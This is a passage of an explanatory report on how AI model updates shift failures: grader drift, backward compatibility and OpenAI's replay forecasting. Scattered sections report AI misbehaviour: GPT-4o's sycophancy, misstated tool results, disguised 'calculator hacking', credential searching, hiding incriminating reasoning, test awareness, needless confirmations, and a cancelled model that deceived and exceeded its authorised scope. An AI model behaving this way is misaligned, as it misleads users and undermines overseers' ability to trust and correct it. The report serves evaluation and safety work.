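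Language models can also describe how two versions differ, as in the method described earlier that tests each proposed difference on held-back prompts. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two versions the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A language model listed the differences between each pair of replies, software grouped similar ones, and a language model summarised each group in a sentence. The method assigned each difference to the version that showed it more often. A grader checked the descriptions on 500 other prompts.

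Kempf and colleagues applied this method to the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a later preview, and found changes that Google hadn't documented. They confirmed by direct counting that the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. A table may be useless to someone listening to the reply, but neither change is a failure in itself, so a person still has to decide which differences are failures.

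The method can find fairly rare behaviour. In a model trained on risky financial advice, it identified harmful advice that appeared in only 3.4% of the test comparisons. But it missed another model's planted assumption that every user is female, because the assumption never appeared in the replies to these prompts.

### When the grader changes

The grader is often a language model too, and updating it can make a system's failures appear to change when they haven't. In the worked example, the old version produced 300 wrong answers and 50 invented sources. Suppose 100 of those wrong answers also cited a source that doesn't exist. If the old grader counts those 100 as wrong answers and the new grader counts them as invented sources, the totals become 200 and 150, although the outputs are the same.

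A newer grader isn't necessarily better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared neighbouring versions in two model families and found only one step that clearly improved accuracy, from a very small Qwen3 model to a larger one. Yu and colleagues' October 2026 study of search-relevance grades, the source of some of the flip rates above, also found no consistent improvement. The table shows how often five successive Qwen models exactly matched human grades on one of that study's test sets.

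| Grader | Simple prompt | Prompt with a list of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 | 27% | 40% |
| Qwen 2 | 46% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 58% | 48% |
| Qwen 3 | 43% | 15% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 36% | 56% |

Moving from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.5 would have made the grader much worse with the simple prompt and better with the other.

Yu and colleagues also examined why newer Gemini Flash models misgraded passages that older ones had graded correctly. With the simple prompt, the most common cause (31% of cases) was focusing too narrowly on one keyword or detail. With the list of questions, it was rejecting marginally relevant passages outright (33%), and in another 18% of cases the model's reasoning was sound but its grade contradicted it. These percentages are rough because Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the models under study, made the diagnoses, and people checked only 50 of them.

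In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) distinguish three ways a grader can change. They had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals.

| What changed | Update | Effect on scores | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient by about a third of a standard deviation | Recalibrate |
| Order | Gemma 3 to 4 | Stricter on weak proposals, more lenient on strong ones | Regrade everything or keep the old grader |
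| Resolution | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals received the same score | Don't use the new grader |

The Gemma case is the most likely to mislead someone comparing groups. The average score barely moved, but scores fell by 0.80 standard deviations for the weakest third of proposals and rose by 0.43 for the strongest third. If two groups of users tended to receive answers of different quality, this grader would make the gap between them appear to widen. The Mistral failure is easy to see in the scores but not in the grader's comments, which remained specific to each proposal. Zhang and Yang propose running about 200 trial gradings on a fixed set of items to identify which kind of change has occurred.

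The simplest protection is to use the same grader, with the same model, prompt and settings, for both versions of the system. If the grader has to change, the developer can regrade the old version's saved outputs with the new grader and compare the two versions using only the new grader's results. In the example, the new grader finds 200 wrong answers and 150 invented sources in the old outputs as well, so the false shift disappears.

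Developers can't always freeze a commercial model. During the essay-grading study *LLM Judges as Raters*, one of the 12 graders became unavailable because its provider had classed it as a legacy model. All five version changes in that study shifted how severely the model graded, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Rescoring 20 fixed essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, and the smallest needed about 100. A developer can therefore keep a set of outputs that people have graded, as Li does, and run the old and new graders on it while both are available. Running an open model on one's own servers avoids the risk of losing access.

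Even a frozen grader can create a false shift if it makes more mistakes on one version's outputs than on the other's, perhaps because the new version writes in a style that is harder to grade. The developer needs to compare the grader's labels with human labels on both versions' outputs, separately for each failure type, because overall agreement can be high even when counts of a rare failure are badly wrong.

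Suppose 50 of 10,000 answers contain invented sources. A grader that catches 40 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other answers will report about 140, even though its labels match people's on 98.9% of answers. If an update to the grader halves its false alarms, it will report about 90. Invented sources will seem to have fallen by about a third, but overall agreement will rise only to 99.4%.

To catch this, people can review a sample of the answers that the grader flagged for each failure type and a sample of those it passed. Around 50 flagged answers per type and version will give a rough estimate of how many are false alarms. Estimating missed failures takes far more reading, because in this example only about one in a thousand passed answers contains an invented source.

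## Experiments with people who rely on the system

A negative flip does the most harm when nobody would think to check the answer. Suppose a doctor uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy whether a patient will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned that its predictions for elderly patients are reliable and no longer questions them. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor may now act on more wrong predictions than before, even though the new version makes fewer of them.

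A user's picture of where a system succeeds and fails is called a *mental model*. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea that an update can be compatible or incompatible with the user's mental model. Their shorter workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, describes the doctor's case and an experiment on the same problem.

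### An update in the middle of a game

In the experiment, workers from the online job marketplace Mechanical Turk inspected boxes on a simulated assembly line. For each box, an AI called Marvin recommended a label, "defective" or "not defective". Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. The worker could instead ask for the correct label, which earned nothing. The true labels were random, so the only way to make money was to learn which kinds of boxes Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

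An update after 75 of the 150 boxes raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, the update was compatible, and Marvin might now fail only on *small* blue squares. For another, it introduced errors on boxes that Marvin used to get right. For a third, Marvin's error pattern stayed the same. A comparison group had no update.

Workers who got the incompatible update did worse than those who got no update, even though the update made Marvin more accurate. The compatible update improved results. The workshop paper's description of the game omits the number of workers and shows the scores only in a graph, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

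Because of how workers are paid, a more accurate Marvin could cost them money. A worker who knows exactly where the original Marvin fails earns $3.20 per 100 boxes by accepting 80 labels and asking for the perfect answer on the other 20. Each new error among the trusted boxes costs 20 cents, because the worker loses the 4 cents and pays the 16-cent penalty. Each corrected error is worth 4 cents, but only after the worker notices the correction. In the worst case, all 15 of the new version's errors fall on trusted boxes, and a worker who hasn't adjusted earns 20 cents per 100 boxes.

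The workers' scores stabilised again as they learned the new pattern. The loss therefore depended on how quickly they relearned, and they saw the result of every decision immediately.

### The compatibility score and a penalty for new errors

Bansal and colleagues define the *compatibility score* as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. It equals 1 minus the negative flip rate when that rate is a share of the old version's correct answers. If the old version gets 800 of 1,000 inputs right and the new one gets 850 right, including 720 of the original 800, the score is 720 ÷ 800 = 0.90. With the same two accuracies, the score could range from 0.81 to 1.

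This score treats all users alike. A stricter definition of harm would count only inputs where a particular user trusts the system, since a new error does less damage if the user would have checked the answer anyway.

To see how compatible ordinary retraining is, Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. All of them got better at ranking cases by risk, but their compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. The 0.40, for one of the hospital classifiers, needs some caution. If the new version was at least as accurate as the old one, a score that low means the old one was right on at most 62.5% of cases, and few hospitals would have relied on a classifier that inaccurate.

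Developers can discourage new errors during training. Training normally minimises a loss, here −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues add a second copy of this loss, multiplied by a weight λ, for every input that the old version got right:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on inputs the old version got right)

The table compares two candidate models on two inputs, with λ = 1. Each candidate gets one input right and one wrong.

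| | Probability of right answer, input the old version got right | Probability of right answer, input the old version got wrong | Ordinary loss | Loss with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate X | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.02 | 1.94 |
| Candidate Y | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.14 | 1.36 |

Ordinary training selects X, which fixes an old error and introduces a new one, while training with the penalty selects Y. In tests on the three prediction tasks, a moderate penalty improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but a strong one reduced accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) fitted the penalty to individual users, which improved the trade-off by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users.

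### Noisy data and components built around the old version

A compatibility score can be high even if every remaining error is new. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 inputs rises from 95% to 99%, and the old version got all ten of the inputs that the new version gets wrong right. The new version is then correct on 940 of the 950 inputs that the old version got right, so the score is 0.99. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) therefore adds a second score, the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made, which is zero in this example.

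They used both scores to study a common kind of update, in which a developer retrains a model on a larger but less carefully labelled dataset. The extra data usually raises overall accuracy, but if the labelling mistakes are mostly in one kind of input, the new errors can be too.

In one test, a model judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The researchers retrained it on four times as many reviews but reversed some labels on reviews containing the word "comedy". When they reversed between 40% and 47% of those labels, accuracy rose for both positive and negative reviews but fell for comedies. At 47%, comedies made up 59.5% of the negative flips, compared with 20% when no labels were reversed. A developer could have found the decline by reading the negative flips, but not by checking accuracy by label alone. The test set had only 400 reviews, so the percentages are rough.

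The penalty for new errors only partly solves this problem. When Srivastava and colleagues mislabelled cars as trucks and trucks as cars in a set of photographs, the penalty improved both accuracy and compatibility, but accuracy on cars and trucks often stayed below overall accuracy.

Other software can rely on a model too. Srivastava and colleagues imagine a finance team that uses a text-reading model to process receipts and keeps a list of fake company names, such as "Nlke". To simulate an update, they retrained a character reader on five times as many images, with a quarter of the labels swapped between "i" and "l" and between "o" and "0". Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%, and on the lower-case "l" from 77% to 17%. Accuracy also fell on the capital "Z", from 79% to 21%, even though they hadn't changed its labels.

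The list of fake names works only if the model reads every character in a name correctly, and the chance of that is the product of the accuracies for each character. The estimated chance of missing "Nlke" rose from 55% to 86%, and the chance of missing "ZUP", a fake of the drink 7UP, rose from 49% to 85%. These figures come from a simulation with a weak reader, not from losses at a real company, but they show how a better model can make the system around it worse.

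A component can also depend on the old version's mistakes. Suppose a model always swaps the day and month in dates, and another program swaps them back. If an update corrects the model, the other program will turn correct dates into wrong ones. A paired comparison of the two versions of the model would record only positive flips, so the developer has to test the whole system to find the problem.

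Prompts are also components of this kind. Yu and colleagues found that the list of questions that reduced negative flips in the update to GPT-5 mini increased them in the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash. The negative flip rate in the Gemini update was 11.5% with the list and 4.8% with the simple prompt.

### Experiments with newer AI systems

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly moved people from one version of a language model to another and measured their mistakes. The closest experiments each cover part of the problem.

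*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment most similar to a version change. In December 2023, 1,893 people each used one of three randomly assigned image generators to reproduce a target picture in ten attempts. People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target than people with DALL-E 2, by about 0.19 standard deviations. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 produced 51% of that gain. The rest came from the longer, more detailed prompts people wrote with the newer model.

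Old habits therefore limited the benefit of the better model, but they didn't make results worse. Each person used only one system, so nobody had to unlearn anything, and everyone could immediately compare each picture with the target.

People also find it hard to judge whether an update has helped. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct a software agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each of five rounds, most participants watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had warned them that updates could make the agent worse.

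When an update made the agent worse across a set of 18 boards, people who watched it on the board they had just corrected chose the better version 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. People who watched it on a board chosen to show the largest difference were right 73% of the time. A user who tries a new model on one familiar request is in a similar position to the first group, but a developer who has run a paired comparison can show users the cases that changed most.

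Accounts from language-model users suggest that they build habits around a particular version. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it after users objected. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI later acknowledged that some users needed more time to move existing work. Users quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) described losing prompts and routines built around GPT-4o's quirks. But these complaints come from people who cared enough to post, and some of them mainly missed the model's conversational style.

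### When users seldom learn that an answer was wrong

Workers in the box game found out after every decision whether Marvin had been right, whereas people who ask a chatbot about a contract or a diet may find out months later or never. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference in feedback matters.

In the third experiment, 420 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then received advice on five of them from a language model. About half held conversations with it and the rest saw only a one-line hint. The model argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer on all four. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student felt very sure of (95% confident on average). The table shows how many students in the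 conversation groups gave up that answer.

| | Model right on the first four | Model wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students never learned it | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, students trusted a model that had always been wrong about as much as one that had always been right (the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). The 67% figure is the most relevant to updates, because those students had checked the model four times and found it reliable before it failed. However, the model had been told to persuade them, and five short conversations are much less than a year of use.

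Without feedback, users never learn where the old version fails, so they have no accurate mental model for an update to invalidate. Moving the errors therefore does less of the damage seen in the box game. But these users won't notice the new errors either, so the damage can continue indefinitely instead of fading as they relearn. For both reasons, the workers' temporary loss can't be used to estimate the loss in ordinary chatbot use.

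Expertise can partly replace feedback in helping users recognize errors. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, most of them nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones even before learning which were wrong. An update can therefore increase harm without increasing the number of errors if it moves errors from subjects users know well to subjects they don't.

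### What behaviour after an update can reveal

Operators can count how often users override an answer, correct it or abandon a task. These counts depend both on how often the system fails and on how often users notice. In the worked example from the start, suppose users notice every unjustified refusal, a fifth of wrong answers and a tenth of invented sources:

| | Failures, old → new | Failures users notice, old → new |
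|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 300 → 150 | 60 → 30 |
| Unjustified refusals | 150 → 100 | 150 → 100 |
| Invented sources | 50 → 250 | 5 → 25 |
| All types | 500 → 500 | 215 → 155 |

If users correct every failure they notice, corrections fall by 28% and the update looks like an improvement. Sorting the corrections by failure type reveals the fivefold rise in invented sources, but only if users are as likely to notice them as they were before the update. If the invented sources have become more convincing, users may correct too few of them for the rise to show.

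Overrides are most informative where users already know something about the subject. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, which gave no feedback, when the model disagreed with students on questions they felt sure about, they adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was right and 53% if it was wrong. On the questions they were least sure about, they followed right and wrong advice about equally often. Students also rated the consistently wrong model as being wrong more often than the consistently right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), so a short survey may add information that the logs of users' choices lack.

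An operator who watches only the first conversation can also miss corrections that users make later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) followed eight people through 182 conversations with language models over two weeks. Participants later changed their rating of how much they trusted an answer in 40 cases and lowered it in 32 of them, often after trying the advice.

A change in how people use a system on one task doesn't necessarily mean that the system has changed on that task. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people carry expectations from one task to another, so new errors in arithmetic could make them override correct answers about grammar. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, trust fell when an image classifier's advice got worse and didn't fully recover when the advice improved. Overrides may therefore stay high after a developer has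 fixed the problem. People may also reword requests out of curiosity. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) found that chatbot users usually settle into fixed phrasing within a few sessions but started experimenting again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

Abandoned tasks are even harder to interpret, because a user who leaves may have given up or may have got what they needed. Errors that users accept do not appear in any of these counts. To find them, an operator has to grade a sample of accepted answers from both versions for each kind of request.

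## Replaying real conversations and watching the release

Users sometimes notice a new failure and like it. OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI knew something had gone wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

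OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations, which run a model on stored prompts, generally looked good before the update launched. So did an *A/B test*, which compares users given the new version, normally chosen at random, with users who keep the old one. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and launched the update.

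### Why approval can rise with a new failure

OpenAI's A/B tests compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage patterns. These measures all depend heavily on whether people like the model, and people often like being told they are right.

Suppose 2% of conversations are about a bad plan. The old version points out the problems, and half of those users approve of its answer. The new version praises the plan, and 90% approve. If approval in all other conversations stays at 70%, overall approval rises from 69.6% to 70.4%. The update has introduced a failure into 2% of conversations, yet it would look like an improvement in an A/B test. A larger test would make that wrong conclusion more certain. To find the problem, a grader has to count the bad plans that each version endorsed.

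The training of the GPT-4o update had a similar weakness. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. The A/B test therefore partly measured whether training had raised this score. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so testing them one at a time would probably not have revealed the problem either.

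### How Deployment Simulation works

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which estimates how often each type of failure will occur before any user sees the new version. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe these steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current version. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
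2. Have the candidate version write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of failure types, then freeze the grader for each type.
5. Use the share of replies that each grader flags as a forecast of that type's rate after release.
6. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new version and compare the results with the forecasts.

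Random sampling makes the forecasts possible. Safety tests usually consist of prompts that developers chose because they are difficult or dangerous, so an 8% failure rate on them doesn't show how often a model will fail in ordinary use.

Real conversations also look less like tests, which matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of records from each group of conventional evaluations.

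The method was tested on four releases of ChatGPT's reasoning models (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4), with about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The four releases give three updates to forecast. The graders looked for 20 types of failure. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine mostly involved dishonesty or evasion, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done.

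The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also left out business accounts, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. If an update mainly broke the reading of uploaded contracts, those failures would therefore not appear in these results.

### What the forecasts got right

The simplest prediction to test is whether a failure type will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared predictions from Deployment Simulation with those from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They could make this comparison for nine of the harmful-content types. Over the three updates, the rates of these nine types changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts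 in 7. Across all 20 types, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes at least that large.

Part of the gap between the two methods comes from how the predictions were scored. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were for extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the test prompts. The method therefore predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. In the other ten cases, Challenging Prompts was right in seven and Deployment Simulation in nine.

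Operators can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so they need to know how often a forecast of a large change comes true. The published rates give a rough answer for the same nine types. Deployment Simulation forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of 27 cases. The rate moved in the forecast direction in ten of those 12, and by a factor of at least 1.5 in seven. Such a forecast is a good reason to read the flagged replies before launch, but it isn't reliable enough to decide whether to launch.

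The audit also did well in its one real trial, a simulation of the GPT-5.1 release run afterwards. GPT-5.1 had introduced a failure that Williams and colleagues call *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for something. The audit found this behaviour, but the failure was fairly common, so the result is little evidence of how the audit would handle a rare one.

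### What the forecasts got wrong

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better for some failure types than for others. The table gives flagged replies per 100,000 for six of the 20 types.

| Failure type | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
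| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that false claims about tools would triple and that needless requests for confirmation would halve, and the first two rows show that both predictions were close. The last row shows a large miss. The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but calculator hacking tripled, and the observed rate was 21 times the forecast.

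Across all 20 types combined, the rate rose only 20%, from about 1,206 flags per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 1,444 for GPT-5.4. One reply can receive several flags.

Contrary to their prediction, Williams and colleagues' forecasts for GPT-5.4 did not beat the simplest possible forecast, that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The simulation's forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 types, but their average score was slightly worse, and the test for an advantage gave a p-value of 0.66.

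That average depends on very few types of failure. The score measures how unlikely the observed number of failures was under each forecast, so errors on common failures count the most. The simulation gained about as much on false claims about tools as it lost on made-up facts. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit, and the gains and losses on the other 17 types almost cancel out.

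A forecast that assumes no change can never reveal a shift, but it does well when most rates barely move, as happened here. The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 types whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine steadier types. This pattern suggests using the simulation to choose which failure types to investigate and keeping the old version's rate as the best guess for the rest.

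It is also slightly generous to call the GPT-5.4 results forecasts. Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the model's release, and registered a second set on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the outcomes couldn't have influenced the forecasts. But the second set came too late to inform any decision about the launch. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures, and both corrections made their method look worse.

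### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can miss because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new version than they had with the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these by running GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations, which gives three rates for each failure type:

- *F*, the forecast, from GPT-5.4's simulated replies in GPT-5.2's conversations
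- *S*, from GPT-5.4's simulated replies in its own later conversations
- *P*, the rate that the graders found in GPT-5.4's real replies

The full error is the product of the two parts:

F ÷ P = (F ÷ S) × (S ÷ P)

The first factor measures the effect of the changed mix of conversations by comparing the same simulated model on two mixes. The second measures how faithful the simulation is by comparing simulated and real replies to the same mix. If one factor is 2 and the other is a half, they cancel out and the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

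The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly faithful simulation, the largest error for any type would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21, so the simulation must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live product's, a problem they have since fixed. It is encouraging that the simulation was the main source of these errors, because engineers can improve a simulation but can't know in advance what people will ask. The method now needs a new trial with the corrected software.

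The changed mix may have a larger effect in other updates. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products, and people used them in similar ways. If a new version can book travel or handle a company's accounts for the first time, the old conversations will contain few such requests to replay.

### Replaying the work of agents

Replay is harder when the system acts as well as talks. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, and each result depends on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Running an untested model on the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the result of each command. To check its realism, they showed a third model a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first, the third model picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time.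 This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past command results and read-only network services.

OpenAI used this approach before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. The grader looked for actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 73 of Sol's sessions and 34 of Astra's. The share of tasks with less serious flags also fell, from 19.5% to 13.6%. But Astra received more flags for searching for credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to other systems.

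Flags may have fallen partly because the grader caught a smaller share of the failures. The grader judged each model by reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found in other tests that Astra was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts.

Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning did so, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Awareness stated in the reasoning therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still could.

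### Replay with public conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay public ones, such as the million in WildChat. These date from 2023 and 2024, and the participants agreed to their publication in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. The resulting failure rates differed from the real ones by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When they used the WildChat rates to predict which of two models would have less of a given failure, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but far too unreliable for judging a single update.

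The age of the conversations matters most for newer uses. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports errors about 37 times as large for the six failure types most tied to agents, such as misreporting the results of tools. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in its sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on these old conversations at close to its real rate, so an outside auditor could have found that failure with a grader that checked for it.

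External auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, their average error on the dishonesty and evasion types was a factor of 3.1 rather than 2.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What a staged release adds

In a staged release, the operator gives the new version to a small share of users and increases that share if nothing goes wrong. If the operator chooses the first users at random, the release is also an experiment. Users of the old and new versions are active during the same weeks, so news events, holidays and exam seasons affect both groups.

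A month-to-month comparison lacks this protection. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical failure type varied more between weeks under a single version than it changed from one version to the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions after launch. The largest shifts, however, were bigger between versions than within them.

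Many staged releases don't choose their early users at random. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out a sequence that runs from research in isolated environments to internal deployment and then to public release. This order limits the harm a bad model can do, but a company's engineers ask for different things than the public does, so failure rates from internal deployment can't be compared directly with those from public use.

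Replay gives both versions identical conversations, so any difference beyond the noise floor comes from the model or the simulation. But the users in those conversations were responding to the old version, so replay can't show them asking the new one a follow-up question, believing its mistake or starting to confide in it. OpenAI's method also generates only one reply per conversation, because simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early trials. A randomised staged release includes users' reactions to the new version, but it also exposes them to its mistakes.

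An operator who both replays old conversations and watches a staged release can estimate how much of a change comes from users. Suppose the old version gives unsafe medical advice in 10 of 10,000 replies. The new version does so in 14 of 10,000 when it replays the old version's conversations, and in 22 of 10,000 when people use it in a staged release. If the replay is a faithful simulation, the model accounts for the rise from 10 to 14, and the rest comes from changes in what people ask and how their conversations develop. For example, people may find the new version more reassuring and bring it more serious symptoms. The staged-release rate best describes the harm, and comparing it with the replay rate suggests where to look for a remedy.

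Catching the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update might have required both replay and a staged release. Much of the flattery was probably visible in single replies, so replaying conversations with a sycophancy grader would have had a good chance of finding it. But OpenAI had no such grader, and sycophancy isn't among the 20 types of failure that Williams and colleagues track, though encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions are similar. Detection before launch would therefore have depended on the audit for unlisted failures. A staged release could have shown whether people came to rely on the flattery over several weeks, but only if OpenAI had measured more than approval.

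To detect a shift in the composition of failures during a staged release, the operator should assign versions by user rather than by message, since someone who receives both versions in one conversation belongs to neither group. The same graders should score random samples of replies from both groups without knowing which version produced them. Replies to the same user tend to resemble each other, so the unit of analysis should be the user rather than the reply.

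### The rarest failures each method can find

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a limit of about one failure in 200,000 messages for its replay experiments. A sample of 200,000 replies would have only a 63% chance of containing at least one failure that rare, and one or two examples are too few to estimate the rate well.

The number of replies an operator has to grade depends on the question they want to answer. The approximate numbers below are for a failure that occurs once in 100,000 replies.

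| Goal | Replies to grade |
|---|---|
| A 95% chance of seeing it at least once | 300,000 |
| A 99.5% chance of seeing it at least ten times | 2 million |
| An 80% chance of detecting that an update has doubled its rate | 2.35 million per version |

The second row uses the standard from Williams and colleagues' audit of real conversations after the GPT-5.4 release. They assumed that the audit would detect any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, this let them rule out new kinds more common than about 0.003%, or one in 35,000. That result depends heavily on the assumption, since an audit could cover ten examples of a subtle failure and miss them all.

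The last row uses the earlier sample-size formula for two separate groups of users, so it applies to a staged release. With replay, pairing could reduce the required sample size to about 780,000 at best.

A staged release can elicit rarer failures because it produces far more replies than anyone would pay to simulate. If 1% of 500 million weekly users receive the new version and each gets ten replies a week, a failure that occurs once in 10 million replies will happen about five times in the first week. Those five would be hard to find among 50 million replies, because a grader that wrongly flags only one reply in 10,000 would produce 5,000 false alarms. For failures this rare, the operator mostly depends on user reports, and users tend not to report failures they like or don't notice.

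Neither method suits a failure so severe that one occurrence is too many. For these cases, OpenAI recommends adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke the failure.

### A release stopped over two failure types

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes expectations of a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised and how it reported its own actions. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi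 Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and, without checking back, went beyond what it was asked to do.

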